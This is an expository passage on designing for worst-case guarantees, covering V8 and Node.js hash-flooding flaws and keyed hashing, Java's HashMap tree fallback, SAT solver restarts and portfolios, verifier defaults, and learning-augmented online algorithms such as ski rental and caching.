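V8, Google's JavaScript engine, runs scripts in the Chrome browser and in Node.js, a widely used platform for web servers. In a browser, hash flooding usually freezes only the tab with the malicious page. Cheung's *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* explains that a Node.js server is more exposed because one malicious request can block the loop that handles everyone's requests.

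V8's hash tables had random seeds, but for about two years the seed in Node.js wasn't secret. Official releases included a snapshot of the engine's memory to make it start faster, and loading the snapshot replaced the random seed with a stored one. Every copy of a given release therefore used the same seed, according to ALT Linux's *ALT PU 2017 2389 1* (2017). V8's *About that hash flooding vulnerability in Node.js…* reports that engineers realized this only in May 2017, during internal discussions. Even a random seed can leak through timing. In *HashWick V8 Vulnerability*, Indutny describes trying to work out V8's seed from small differences in how long a server takes to process various inputs. His first attack worked only from the same machine as the server, and he called the results of his second round of experiments "murky".

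The next failure came when V8 switched to rapidhash, a hash function whose mixing steps use several constants. Those constants also need to be random, but a configuration gap left them hard-coded. Node.js' *Tuesday, July 15, 2025 Security Releases* (2025) warned that attackers could generate collisions without knowing the seed, and rated the flaw, CVE-2025-27209, as high severity. The V8 team didn't classify it as a security vulnerability. Node.js temporarily went back to an older seeded function, and later versions generate the constants at random when the program starts.

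Even after this repair, V8 didn't use the seed when hashing strings that look like whole numbers, such as "1234". If the number fit in 24 bits, V8 used the number itself as most of the hash. The number of slots is a power of two, so in a table with 32,768 slots, "1234" and "34002" start in the same slot because they differ by 32,768. Anyone could compute more such strings with simple arithmetic.

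These strings go into a global table where V8 keeps one copy of each short string. Reading JSON, a common data format for web requests, adds strings to the table automatically. Cheung reports that a payload of about 2 MB could stall the parser for about half a minute on a powerful laptop. OSV's *CVE-2026-21717* (2026) lists the flaw in Node.js versions 20, 22, 24 and 25 and rates its severity as medium, 5.9 out of 10.

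The score is moderate because the attack depends heavily on the server. Express, a popular web framework for Node.js, rejects request bodies over 100 KB by default. That limit is a twentieth of the demonstrated payload. Since processing time grows roughly with the square of the payload size, a 100 KB payload would cause a delay about 400 times shorter, or less than a tenth of a second.

### A keyed hash that V8 can reverse

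V8 needed to recover the number from the hash of these strings, so it could not hash them like all the others. When a program converts "42" to a number or uses it to look up an array element, V8 reads the value directly from the stored hash without parsing the text. The replacement had to be a keyed permutation, a secret rearrangement of the 2²⁴ possible values that an attacker cannot predict but a program with the key can quickly reverse.

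Cheung first tried two simple candidates. XORing the number with a secret is easy to reverse, but two numbers that share low bits still share them afterwards, and the low bits usually determine the slot. Multiplying by a secret odd number and adding another has the same fault, since the low bits of the result depend only on the low bits of the input.

The version that shipped in March 2026 does the following three times, with a different secret odd multiplier mᵢ each time:

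1. x ← x XOR (x shifted right by 12 bits)
2. x ← x · mᵢ mod 2²⁴

It finishes with one more shift and XOR. Multiplication carries information from low bits to high bits, and the shift brings information from the high half back to the low half. Both steps are reversible. Repeating the shift and XOR undoes that step, because the shift of 12 bits is half the 24-bit width, and multiplying by the inverse of mᵢ modulo 2²⁴ undoes the multiplication. V8 computes the inverses once, at startup.

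To check the mixing, Cheung measured diffusion, the extent to which changing one input bit affects every output bit. Ideally, flipping any input bit flips each output bit half the time. The bias score is 0 when this holds and 1,000 when there is no diffusion.

| Construction | Bias with default constants |
|---|---|
| Number unchanged | 1,000 |
| XOR with a secret | 1,000 |
| Multiply and add | 797.5 |
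| One round | 446.9 |
| Two rounds | 3.4 |

Two rounds had seemed good enough, but the team added a third after Cheung tested 50 randomly generated sets of secrets. With two rounds, the bias averaged 7.92 and reached 40.37 for the worst set. With three, the average was 0.50 and the maximum 1.68. The extra round changed speed on four JavaScript benchmark suites by no more than 0.2%.

A good hash function needs low bias, but low bias doesn't prove that attackers can't find collisions. Cheung treats the measurement as a quick check made under a release deadline. The design has no proof of a collision bound like Carter and Wegman's, and its secret is fairly small. V8 takes each multiplier from the lowest 24 bits of a rapidhash constant, which must be odd and have exactly four 1s in every byte. There are therefore 35 × 70 × 70 = 171,500 possible multipliers, and at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ combinations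 of three. That is fewer than the number of possible 64-bit secret keys, which Donenfeld considers easy to search.

An attacker needs hash values to test guesses against, however, and the design assumes that the attacker sends data from a remote machine and never sees one. Cheung also assumes that network delays and server load make timing attacks impractical, and that the code Node.js runs and the infrastructure underneath it are trustworthy. Cheung expects ordinary servers to limit the size and rate of requests, and other strings in the shared table to make its layout hard to predict. V8's garbage collector, which removes data no longer in use, helps keep collisions from building up between requests.

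These assumptions seem reasonable for a typical web server. They would not hold for a program that revealed the hash values or let an attacker measure timing precisely, and better diffusion wouldn't fix that.

### Watching for collisions instead

Keyed hashing gives a probabilistic guarantee that holds only while the key stays secret and every path into the table uses it. When one of these conditions failed in V8, the tables still gave correct answers and ran normally on ordinary data. Keyed hashing has no monitor and no rule for switching to a fallback, so the running program did not detect the failure and had no other method to use if an attacker found it first.

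A program can also check for excessive collisions during a lookup. Crosby and Wallach found such a check in djbdns, Bernstein's server for internet domain names. Its cache used a deterministic hash function, but a lookup stopped after following a list for 100 entries and treated the item as missing. This is safe for a cache because it can fetch the item again. A table holding the only copy of its data can't do this, because an entry beyond the limit would be effectively lost.

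Since Java 8, Java's HashMap has had a true fallback, the red-black tree, which is a sorted structure that keeps itself balanced. When the list in one slot grows beyond eight entries, the table converts the list to a tree, or grows instead if it has fewer than 64 slots. The length of the list is the monitor, and eight entries is the limit in the switch rule. Searching a balanced tree of k entries takes on the order of log k steps, so inserting 100,000 colliding keys takes a few million steps at most instead of 5 billion. This bound holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and every value it produces.

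Trees take more memory than lists, so the table uses them only where necessary. With well-spread keys and half as many keys as slots, only about 6 slots in 100 million would hold exactly eight entries, and fewer still would hold more. The fallback therefore adds almost no overhead in normal use, as with introsort's switch to heapsort.

The tree fallback is reliably fast only if HashMap can order the keys, much as sorting needs a consistent comparison function. HashMap orders a tree by the full hash values and breaks ties by the keys' natural order, such as alphabetical order for strings. If an attacker can supply keys that have equal hash values and no natural order, a lookup may have to search the whole tree, and inserting n keys can take quadratic time again.

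## Solver timeouts, restarts and portfolios

Introsort can switch to heapsort, and Java's HashMap can turn a long list into a tree, because both have a second method with a good worst-case guarantee. Designers of logic solvers have no such method, so they use timeouts, restarts and portfolios of several solvers to limit the time lost on slow runs.

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of clauses, such as "x or not y", all of which must hold. Trying every assignment is impractical, because 300 variables allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. SAT is also NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every formula would yield fast methods for many other problems that still lack them after decades of work. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists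 doubt that one exists.

Yet solvers solve many industrial formulas quickly. *A Comprehensive Study of k-Portfolios of Recent SAT Solvers* (Bach, Iser and Böhm, 2022) lists hardware and software verification, product configuration, cryptanalysis and planning among their uses. A SAT solver has no worst-case fallback, because every known alternative also takes exponential time on some formulas. Most guarantees in this field are therefore relative, meaning that the running time will not be much worse than that of the best available solver or restart schedule, which may still be very long.

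### Heavy-tailed run times

A backtracking solver picks a variable, guesses its value and works out what follows from the clauses. If some clause can no longer be true, the solver backs up to an earlier guess and tries the other value. Given enough time, it either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

Often several variables look equally good to try next. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues made solvers break such ties at random and ran them up to 10,000 times on the same problem. One problem was to complete an 11 × 11 Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% hadn't finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% hadn't finished after a million.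 Only the random choices differed between runs, so the difficulty can't have come from the problem alone.

Gomes and colleagues modeled these run times with heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability that a run takes more than x steps falls only as a power of x:

P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α), with 0 < α < 2.

With α = 0.5, allowing 100 times as many steps reduces the share of unfinished runs only by a factor of 10. Under a normal distribution, it would fall practically to zero. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the sample average never settles because larger samples keep including runs long enough to shift it. The estimates of α for eight combinations of problem and solver ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. A backtracking search actually has a finite number of branches and so a finite mean, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and runs rarely get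 near it.

This probably happens because a few critical variables largely determine the rest. A run that happens to set them well at the start finishes almost immediately, but one that makes a bad choice early can search exponentially many possibilities that contain no solution before it returns to the mistake.

### Restarts

The remedy for rare, very long runs is to give up early and try again with new random choices. Suppose a run takes 1 second with probability 0.9 and a million seconds otherwise. The mean run time is about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours. If the solver restarts whenever a run exceeds 1 second, it needs 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the mean total time falls to 1.11 seconds.

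In general, let c be the cutoff after which the solver restarts, and p the probability that a run finishes by then. The expected total time is

c(1 − p)/p + the average length of the runs that finish by c.

The first term is the time lost on abandoned runs. In the example, it is 0.11 seconds, and the second term is 1 second.

Restarts also remove the heavy tail. A solver that is still working after s steps has abandoned s/c runs (rounded down), and each run had a probability of 1 − p of failing. If the runs are independent, then

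P(total > s) ≤ (1 − p)^⌊s/c⌋,

which falls exponentially whatever the original distribution looked like. In the example, the probability of needing more than 10 seconds is at most one in ten billion. The fallback here is the same solver with different random choices, which has no better guarantee than the first attempt. The bound comes entirely from the independence of the attempts.

The size of the gain depends on the cutoff. Gomes and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs on a planning problem that involved moving packages between cities by truck and airplane.

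| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Mean total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff in the table, the solver abandons more than 99% of its runs, but each abandoned run uses only 16 backtracks. A cutoff of 4 is nearly as bad as one of 128,000.

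With restarts, the solver took 95 seconds on average for this problem, compared with 108 minutes for the original deterministic version. On a circuit design problem, it took 165 seconds where the original had run for over 24 hours without an answer. A schedule for a 16-team sports league took 1.4 hours instead of more than 24. On a block-stacking problem, which had no heavy tail, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23.

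These figures probably overstate the method's benefit a little. To find good cutoffs, Gomes and colleagues ran up to 10,000 trials per problem where they could, and the solution times don't appear to include those trials. A user with a single new formula has no such trial data for choosing a cutoff.

Restarts did not bring comparable gains on problems without a solution. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails there, presumably because the solver has to rule out every possibility, however lucky its guesses. A fixed cutoff can even do harm. If every run needs more than c steps to prove that no solution exists, p is zero, and a solver that would eventually have finished without the cutoff restarts forever.

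Modern solvers avoid most of this problem by learning from dead ends. When they reach one, they add a clause that records the cause, and they keep many of these clauses when they restart. They lose less work that way, but their runs are no longer independent, so the formula above doesn't strictly apply.

How much restarts help also depends on the kind of solver. Lorenz and Nickerl (2019), in *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, studied a local search solver, which starts from a random assignment and repeatedly changes one variable. On 1,632 random formulas, restarting at the best time for each formula would have made it only 1.39 times as fast on average. When they predicted the restart time from the formula, the overall speedup fell to 1.06. The fixed restart times that a parallel version of the same solver had used for all formulas were far too short for some of them.

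Gomes and colleagues got their speedups from power-law tails, but restarts can also help when tails are lighter. A runtime distribution is long-tailed if a run that has already lasted very long will almost certainly last a good while longer. Wörz and Lorenz (2021) proved in *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* that for every such distribution, some restart time lowers the mean runtime. The theorem doesn't give the best restart time or show that the gain is large.

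### Luby's sequence

In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out what to do when nothing is known about the run times. If the full distribution were known, the best strategy would be a fixed cutoff. Without that knowledge, they proposed runs of the following lengths, in some fixed unit:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Whenever the solver has completed two runs of the same length, its next run is twice as long. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length takes up 8 of the 32 units. After 2ᵏ − 1 runs, the solver has used k different lengths and spent 2ᵏ⁻¹ units on each.

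The sequence works because of this equal division. Suppose the best fixed cutoff is 6 units. Runs of 8 units are at least as likely to succeed, take at most a third longer, and receive a 1/k share of the time. Since k grows only as the logarithm of the total time, not knowing the right cutoff multiplies the running time by a logarithmic factor. If ℓ is the expected time with the best fixed cutoff, the expected time with Luby's sequence is at most a constant times ℓ(1 + log ℓ). Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also proved that no schedule improves on this by more than a constant factor without some knowledge of the distribution.

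The sequence also prevents endless restarting on formulas with no solution, because its runs get longer without limit and one is eventually long enough to complete the proof.

Gomes and colleagues found in their experiments that the schedule often converged too slowly. They point out that the analysis assumes no prior information and unlimited time, whereas users often know something about similar problems or have a deadline. Walsh's competing schedule multiplies the cutoff by a constant factor after each restart, so it reaches long runs much sooner.

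### Running several solvers at once

Restarts help when a solver's running time varies by chance between runs, but not when the solver is bad at a certain kind of formula. A different solver may do well on those formulas. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2008) traces the term "algorithm portfolio" to Huberman, Lukose and Hogg, who used it in 1997 for running several algorithms in parallel, possibly with different shares of processor time. The term now covers almost any method that combines several solvers.

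When k solvers take turns in equal shares, they need at most k times as long as the best of them would alone, as with the side-by-side methods that Kao and colleagues analyzed. They are still slow on a formula that is hard for every solver.

Suppose that solver A takes 10 seconds on 99% of inputs and 10,000 seconds on the rest, while solver B always takes 100 seconds.

| Strategy | Easy for A (99%) | Hard for A (1%) | Mean |
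|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 s | 10,000 s | 109.9 s |
| B alone | 100 s | 100 s | 100 s |
| A and B in equal shares | 20 s | 200 s | 21.8 s |
| A for 10 s, then B | 10 s | 110 s | 11.0 s |

Either combination is far better on average than A or B alone. The last strategy is a hybrid design in the strict sense, with a timeout as its switch rule. Its worst case under the general bound is 110 seconds, with 10 for the attempt and 100 for the fallback.

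The sequential strategy depends on a well-chosen timeout. If the timeout is 20 seconds, the mean rises only to 11.1 seconds. If it is 9 seconds, A never finishes, and every input takes 109 seconds. A designer who is unsure should set the timeout too high rather than too low, or run both solvers in equal shares, which requires no timeout. Both strategies gain much less if A and B tend to be slow on the same inputs.

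With a separate processor for each solver, the factor k should in theory disappear. *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?* (Kashgarani and Kotthoff, 2021) tested this on a 32-core machine with 39 solvers and 381 formulas. The share of runs that reached the 5,000-second time limit rose from 47% when the solvers ran one at a time to 86% when 32 ran together. Each solver had its own core, but they competed for memory and caches and slowed one another down. Running 32 solvers in parallel gave worse results than having a learned model pick one solver for each formula, even though the model often didn't pick the best one.

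### Choosing a solver for each formula

Xu and colleagues built SATzilla, which chooses a solver by predicting how long each one will take. They first ran every candidate on thousands of formulas from earlier competitions and fitted a model of each solver's running time.

1. Run a solver called March for 5 seconds, then a local search solver for 2 seconds, and stop if either finds the answer.
2. Compute 48 features of the formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables and the progress made in short trial searches, within a limit of 60 seconds.
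3. Predict each solver's running time from the features and run the one with the lowest prediction.
4. If that solver crashes, run the next best.
5. If the features can't be computed in time, skip the prediction and run the backup solver.

The first step handles easy formulas, for which computing the features might take longer than finding a solution. March solved 43% of the formulas in its 5 seconds, and the local search solver solved 14.5% of the remainder in 2 seconds. Xu and colleagues chose the local search solver partly because its run times were almost uncorrelated with March's.

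A solver's performance on typical inputs can be a poor guide to how well it will work as a fallback. Over the whole collection, March was the best single solver, solving 73% of the formulas that at least one candidate could solve, while Eureka solved only 57%. But the backup runs only on formulas that the first step leaves unsolved and whose features take too long to compute. Eureka did best on those, so Xu and colleagues made it the backup.

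Versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. However, SATzilla does not monitor the chosen solver's progress, so if a prediction is badly wrong, that solver can run until the overall time limit even when another would have finished in a minute. The backup covers a failure to predict, which is easy to detect, but not a wrong prediction. An equal-shares portfolio is usually slower, but it has the factor-k guarantee.

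Adding solvers to a portfolio soon brings little benefit. Bach and colleagues scored 48 solvers from the 2020 competition by average running time, counting each unsolved formula as twice the time limit. The best single solver's score was 5.5 times that of a hypothetical selector that always picks the fastest of the 48 for each formula. A perfect selector limited to the five most complementary solvers scored within a factor of 1.9 of that ideal, and one with ten solvers scored within a factor of 1.25.

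The learned selectors that Bach and colleagues trained fell far short of these figures. Their performance stopped improving after three solvers on the 2020 data and after four on the 2021 data. An extra solver can't hurt a perfect selector, but it gives an imperfect one another chance to choose badly. The strongest individual solvers also don't necessarily make the best small portfolio. In 2021 the competition gave a special prize to a variant of the solver CaDiCaL that was uncompetitive on its own but belonged to the best pair.

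### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual SAT Competition has separate tracks for single-core and parallel solvers. The 2025 figures below come from *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 figures come from *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group that develops the parallel solver MallobSat.

| Track | Processors | Time limit | Solved by the winner |
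|---|---|---|---|
| Main, 2025 | 1 core | 5,000 s | 327 |
| Parallel, 2025 | 64 threads | 1,000 s | 337 |
| Main, 2026 | 1 core | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel, 2026 | 32 cores | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud, 2026 | 800 cores | 200 s | 301 |

The formulas change every year, so the totals for 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable. In 2026, the parallel winner could use 32,000 core-seconds on each formula, 6.4 times as many as the main winner, and it solved 24 more formulas. The cloud entry, the only one to qualify for its track, could use 160,000 core-seconds per formula and solved one more than the parallel winner. If the tracks used the same formulas, extra processors mostly produced answers sooner and made relatively few of the remaining formulas solvable.

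MallobSat won the parallel track in both years, and by then it was hardly a portfolio. Its 2025 description was titled "MallobSat naps", with "naps" standing for "not a portfolio solver", according to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025). SAtRes' *SAT'25 Best Paper Award* (2025) says the design replaces a mix of different solvers with many nearly identical ones that share the clauses they learn. Each shared clause lets the others skip part of the search. The design remained competitive on up to 3,072 cores and is simpler to analyze than a mix of opaque solvers. A mix protects against the weaknesses of any one solver, but on these formulas sharing clauses seems to have replaced much of that benefit.

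The 2026 competition also had separate sub-tracks for solvers that AI systems had written or tuned. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* applied the same rules and limits to them as to other solvers, but excluded them from the regular prizes and promised an award for the best in each track. SAtRes's report names only the regular winners. Outside the competition, Sun, Ye and colleagues used large language models to rewrite parts of a SAT solver. They claim a 30% improvement over the state of the art across a range of datasets, based on their own measurements, but a gain in average speed wouldn't rule out much longer times on some formulas.

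### Checkable answers

A solver may contain unnoticed errors, whether it was rewritten by a language model or written by people. A portfolio that accepts the first answer seems especially vulnerable, because a faulty solver may return a wrong answer before the correct solvers finish. SAT solvers avoid this danger because an independent program can check their answers.

If the answer is "satisfiable", the solver also outputs an assignment. The checker verifies it by substituting the values into every clause, regardless of how the solver found them. This takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

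For "unsatisfiable", the solver has to supply a proof, a list of new clauses that follow from earlier ones and end in a contradiction. Take the formula with these four clauses:

- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

The first two imply x, because one of them would fail if x were false. The last two imply not x. x and not x can't both be true, so the formula has no solution. Proofs for industrial formulas can fill many gigabytes, but each step is simple enough for a small program to check. Researchers have formally verified several of these checkers.

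If a correct checker verifies every answer, adding an untrusted solver to a portfolio can waste time and memory but can't make the portfolio give a wrong answer. The checker doesn't verify that the formula expresses the question the user meant to ask. It also doesn't stop a malicious solver from deleting files, so the operating system has to isolate the solver.

Codel and colleagues report that checking an unsatisfiability proof takes roughly as long as solving the formula. In 2025, the main track allowed 5,000 seconds for the solver and 45,000 for the checker, and if the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. Some runs crashed because very large proofs exhausted the memory. The organizers disqualified any solver that gave an incorrect assignment or called a formula unsatisfiable when it had a known solution.

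The rules are looser for parallel solvers, which in 2026 had to supply an assignment for satisfiable formulas but no proof for unsatisfiable ones. The lack of a proof matters more for solvers that share clauses than for an ordinary portfolio. If a bug in one copy produces a clause that doesn't follow from the formula, the other copies may use it and all reach the same wrong conclusion. SAtRes also entered a version of its solver that checked proofs while running. It did significantly worse, though this may be partly because it used a different underlying solver. At the same conference, the group presented a proof format that lets many processors write and check parts of a proof in parallel.

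Without proofs, a negative answer is much less trustworthy. PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), the results page for a contest on a related type of problem, warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer "is not reliable". The organizers can check only that no other solver found a solution. This check catches an error only if another solver finds a solution, so it is nearly useless on the hardest problems, which few solvers can handle.

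### When the answer is "unknown"

A timeout limits how long a solver runs, but if the solver reaches it, the formula remains unsolved. The competition's output format allows "unknown" as a result, along with "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". The winner of the 2025 main track left 73 of 400 formulas unsolved, and any program that calls a solver has to handle such cases.

The worst mistake is to treat "unknown" as "unsatisfiable". In software verification, the formula is often satisfiable exactly when the program has a bug, so a satisfying assignment describes an input that triggers it. "Unsatisfiable" then means that no such bug exists within the limits of the model. If a developer reads a timeout as "no bug found" and releases the program, the solver's hardest cases go unchecked. The calling program therefore needs a safe default for when the solver returns "unknown".

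Users with sufficient privileges can load small eBPF programs into the Linux kernel, for instance to filter network traffic. A faulty memory access there could crash the machine or expose its data, so before a program runs, a verifier in the kernel follows the program's possible paths and checks every operation. Like a SAT solver, the verifier faces an explosion of cases. Each branch can double the number of paths, so twenty independent branches in a row allow 2²⁰ paths, or about a million.

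The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier merges paths that lead to equivalent states, which lets it finish checking most programs. If it has processed a million instructions without finishing, the kernel refuses to load the program. Some rejected programs are safe, and their developers have to simplify loops or split the code until the verifier can finish. Developers usually learn of the problem when the program is loaded and can fix it then, whereas running an unchecked program could do far more harm. Rejecting programs by default helps only when the verifier can't reach a decision. If a bug makes it approve an unsafe program, the kernel loads that program, and Linux developers have had to fix several such bugs.

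Amazon faces a similar choice when it analyzes access policies, the rules for who may read or change a customer's data in its cloud. Its tool Zelkova translates a question about a policy into a logical formula that can also contain text and numbers, sends it to several solvers, and takes the first answer. By 2022, Amazon was making about a billion solver calls a day this way. A portfolio suits this task because customers write many kinds of policies, and a solver that is excellent on most of them may stall on a few.

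Amazon's storage service, S3, treats a policy as public, meaning that it makes data public, unless analysis establishes otherwise. If the analysis is undecided, S3 may therefore refuse a harmless policy when the customer has blocked public access. The opposite default would occasionally leave private data open to anyone.

The right default depends on the question as well as the system. If a hospital wants to know whether a policy still lets doctors open patient records, it would be dangerous to assume that they can. An undecided case should count as a possible lockout, so that someone tests the policy before it takes effect. In timetabling, having no timetable is rarely acceptable, so the best default may be last term's timetable with a few manual changes.

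An attacker can write a policy or program too complicated for the analysis to finish, just as an attacker can give introsort a killer sequence. If the checker approved undecided cases, this would be an easy way to bypass it. The Linux rule prevents this because the kernel rejects programs that are too complex to check as well as those that are provably unsafe.

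## Algorithms with predictions: what a worst-case guarantee costs

SATzilla has a backup for formulas on which it can't make a prediction, but not for wrong predictions. Since 2018, theorists have designed algorithms that use a machine-learned prediction and still have a worst-case guarantee when the prediction is wrong. For some problems, they have worked out exactly how much performance an algorithm must give up to have that guarantee.

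A worst-case guarantee sometimes requires very little extra work. *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) gives the example of finding an item in a sorted list with the help of a predicted position. The program checks that position first. If the item lies further on, the program checks 2, 4, 8 and so on positions ahead until it has passed the item, then runs a binary search on the interval. If the prediction is off by e positions, this takes about 2 log₂ e checks. In a list of a million items, an error of 8 positions requires about 6 checks and the worst possible error about 40, compared with 20 for binary search without a prediction. Because the list is sorted, the first check reveals any error. In most of the problems below, an error becomes apparent only after the algorithm has acted on the prediction.

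### Consistency and robustness

The standard measure for an online algorithm is its competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio of its cost to the lowest cost achievable with perfect foresight, so a ratio of 1 is perfect. When the algorithm uses a prediction, this ratio depends on the size of the prediction error. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, calls an algorithm β-consistent if its ratio is β when the prediction is exactly right, and γ-robust if its ratio never exceeds γ, however wrong the prediction is.

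Both numbers are worst cases over all inputs, and neither depends on how often the prediction is right. (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii use "robust" for something else, a gradual loss of performance as the error grows, and call the upper limit "competitiveness".)

### Ski rental

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. A company deciding whether to rent or buy servers has much the same problem. If the season lasts x days, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of x and b.

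Without a prediction, the best deterministic rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. With b = 100, the skier pays at most 99 + 100 = 199 when 100 would have been enough, so the ratio is just under 2.

Suppose a model predicts the length of the season. The obvious rule is to buy at once if the prediction is at least b days and otherwise rent throughout. This rule is 1-consistent but has no robustness bound. If the prediction is 50 days and the skier skis for 10,000, the skier pays 10,000 instead of 100.

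Kumar and colleagues limit the damage with a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust in the prediction:

- if the prediction is at least b days, buy on day λb;
- if it is shorter, buy on day b/λ.

Both are rounded up to whole days. Take b = 100 and λ = 0.5. After a prediction of a long season, the skier rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, paying 149. If the prediction was right, the best possible cost is 100 and the ratio is 1.49. In the worst case, the season ends on day 50, renting throughout would have cost 50, and the ratio is 2.98. After a prediction of a short season, the skier rents for up to 199 days and buys on day 200. This is optimal if the prediction was right. If it was wrong, the skier pays at most 299 when the best possible cost is 100, a ratio of 2.99.

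The general bounds follow in the same way. If a long prediction is correct, the rule costs at most λb + b and the optimal cost is b, so the rule is (1 + λ)-consistent. If a season predicted to be long ends on the day of purchase, the rule costs at most (1 + λ)b and the optimal cost is λb. If a season predicted to be short goes on past day b/λ, the rule costs at most b/λ + b and the optimal cost is b. The ratio in both of these cases is 1 + 1/λ, so the rule is (1 + 1/λ)-robust.

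| λ | Purchase day, long prediction | Purchase day, short prediction | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

With λ = 1 the rule ignores the prediction.

After a short prediction, the rule is the usual hybrid design. Renting is the main method, the count of days is the monitor, and buying is the fallback, so B + S + F is 199 + 0 + 100. After a long prediction, however, no fallback can undo a mistaken purchase, because the skier can't return the skis. The rule therefore has to protect the skier before the purchase, by renting for 49 days, and that rent is unnecessary whenever the prediction is right.

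Kumar and colleagues simulated the rule with b = 100, λ = 0.5 and seasons of 1 to 400 days. It did better on average than the best randomized rule without predictions, even when the predictions had a standard error of nearly 200 days. But the simulated errors were random and centered on the true value, which makes them much easier to handle than the errors the robustness bound covers.

Choosing the purchase day at random improves the tradeoff between consistency and robustness. For large b, the randomized version has a consistency of λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) and a robustness of about 1/(1 − e^(−λ)). At a robustness of 3, its consistency is about 1.22, compared with 1.5 without randomization. These ratios are based on expected cost and assume that the season's length doesn't depend on the random choice. The 2024 version corrects the robustness bound, which for b = 100 rises from the 3.06 implied by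 the original proof to 3.09.

### Why better consistency costs robustness

No deterministic rule can be 1.5-consistent and have a robustness well below 3. Gollapudi and Panigrahi proved this in *Online Algorithms for Rent-Or-Buy with Expert Advice* (2019), as did Wei and Zhang in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020).

Suppose b = 100 and the prediction is 300 days. If the prediction is right, the best possible cost is 100, so a 1.5-consistent rule may spend at most 150. The skier therefore can't rent for the whole season and must buy by day 51, after at most 50 days of rent. Until then, the skier can't tell a 300-day season from one that is about to end. If the season ends on day 51, the skier has paid 150 when the best possible cost was 51, a ratio of 2.94, and buying earlier raises the worst ratio. As b grows, this lower bound approaches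 3, and for general λ it approaches 1 + 1/λ, so Kumar and colleagues' rule is essentially optimal. Wei and Zhang also proved a lower bound for randomized rules, which matches the randomized version when b is large.

The same trade-off appears in other problems. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) is about choosing points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. In a star-shaped network, choosing the outer points one by one corresponds to renting, and choosing the center corresponds to buying. Any deterministic algorithm with a robustness of 1 + 1/λ therefore also has a consistency of at least 1 + λ in this problem.

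The performance given up for a worst-case guarantee varies by problem. Kumar and colleagues also studied scheduling jobs of unknown length on one processor to minimize the sum of their finishing times. Running jobs in order of predicted length, shortest first, is optimal if the predictions are right, but its worst-case ratio grows with the number of jobs. Dividing the processor equally among all unfinished jobs has a ratio of at most 2. Kumar and colleagues run both methods at once, similar to a solver portfolio. If each method gets half the processor, the ratio is at most 1.5 when the predictions are right and at most 4 when they are arbitrarily wrong.

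For two jobs, Wei and Zhang found a much better algorithm, which can be tuned to be nearly optimal when predictions are correct while its ratio never exceeds 2. For n jobs, any algorithm with perfect consistency has a robustness of at least n. That guarantee offers no protection, because any schedule that keeps the processor busy achieves a ratio of n.

### Caching

In caching with predictions, each page request comes with a prediction of when the program will next request that page. If the predictions are right, evicting the page whose next request is furthest away gives the fewest possible misses.

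Lykouris and Vassilvitskii show how badly this can go with only a few wrong forecasts. Suppose a cache has room for two pages, and a program requests page a once, then b and c alternately 50 times each, and then repeats the sequence. The forecast always puts the next request for a two steps ahead, when it is actually 101 steps away. Even after the forecast time passes, the cache keeps a because its predicted request is still the earliest. Pages b and c must share the other slot, so each request for one evicts the other. The cache misses 100 times per round, while the best policy misses twice. Only two of the 101 forecasts in each round are wrong, and longer rounds can make the ratio of the cache's misses to the best policy's arbitrarily large.

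Evicting any page whose forecast time has passed would fix this example but fail on others. If the forecasts for three useful pages are always slightly too early, the cache repeatedly evicts them and keeps a page the program rarely needs.

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii instead built the forecasts into an existing method, Marker, which works in phases. It marks each page the program requests and evicts only unmarked pages, chosen at random. When every cached page is marked and another miss occurs, Marker clears the marks and starts a new phase. Marker's ratio is at most 2Hₖ, where k is the cache size and Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. This bound grows only as the logarithm of k.

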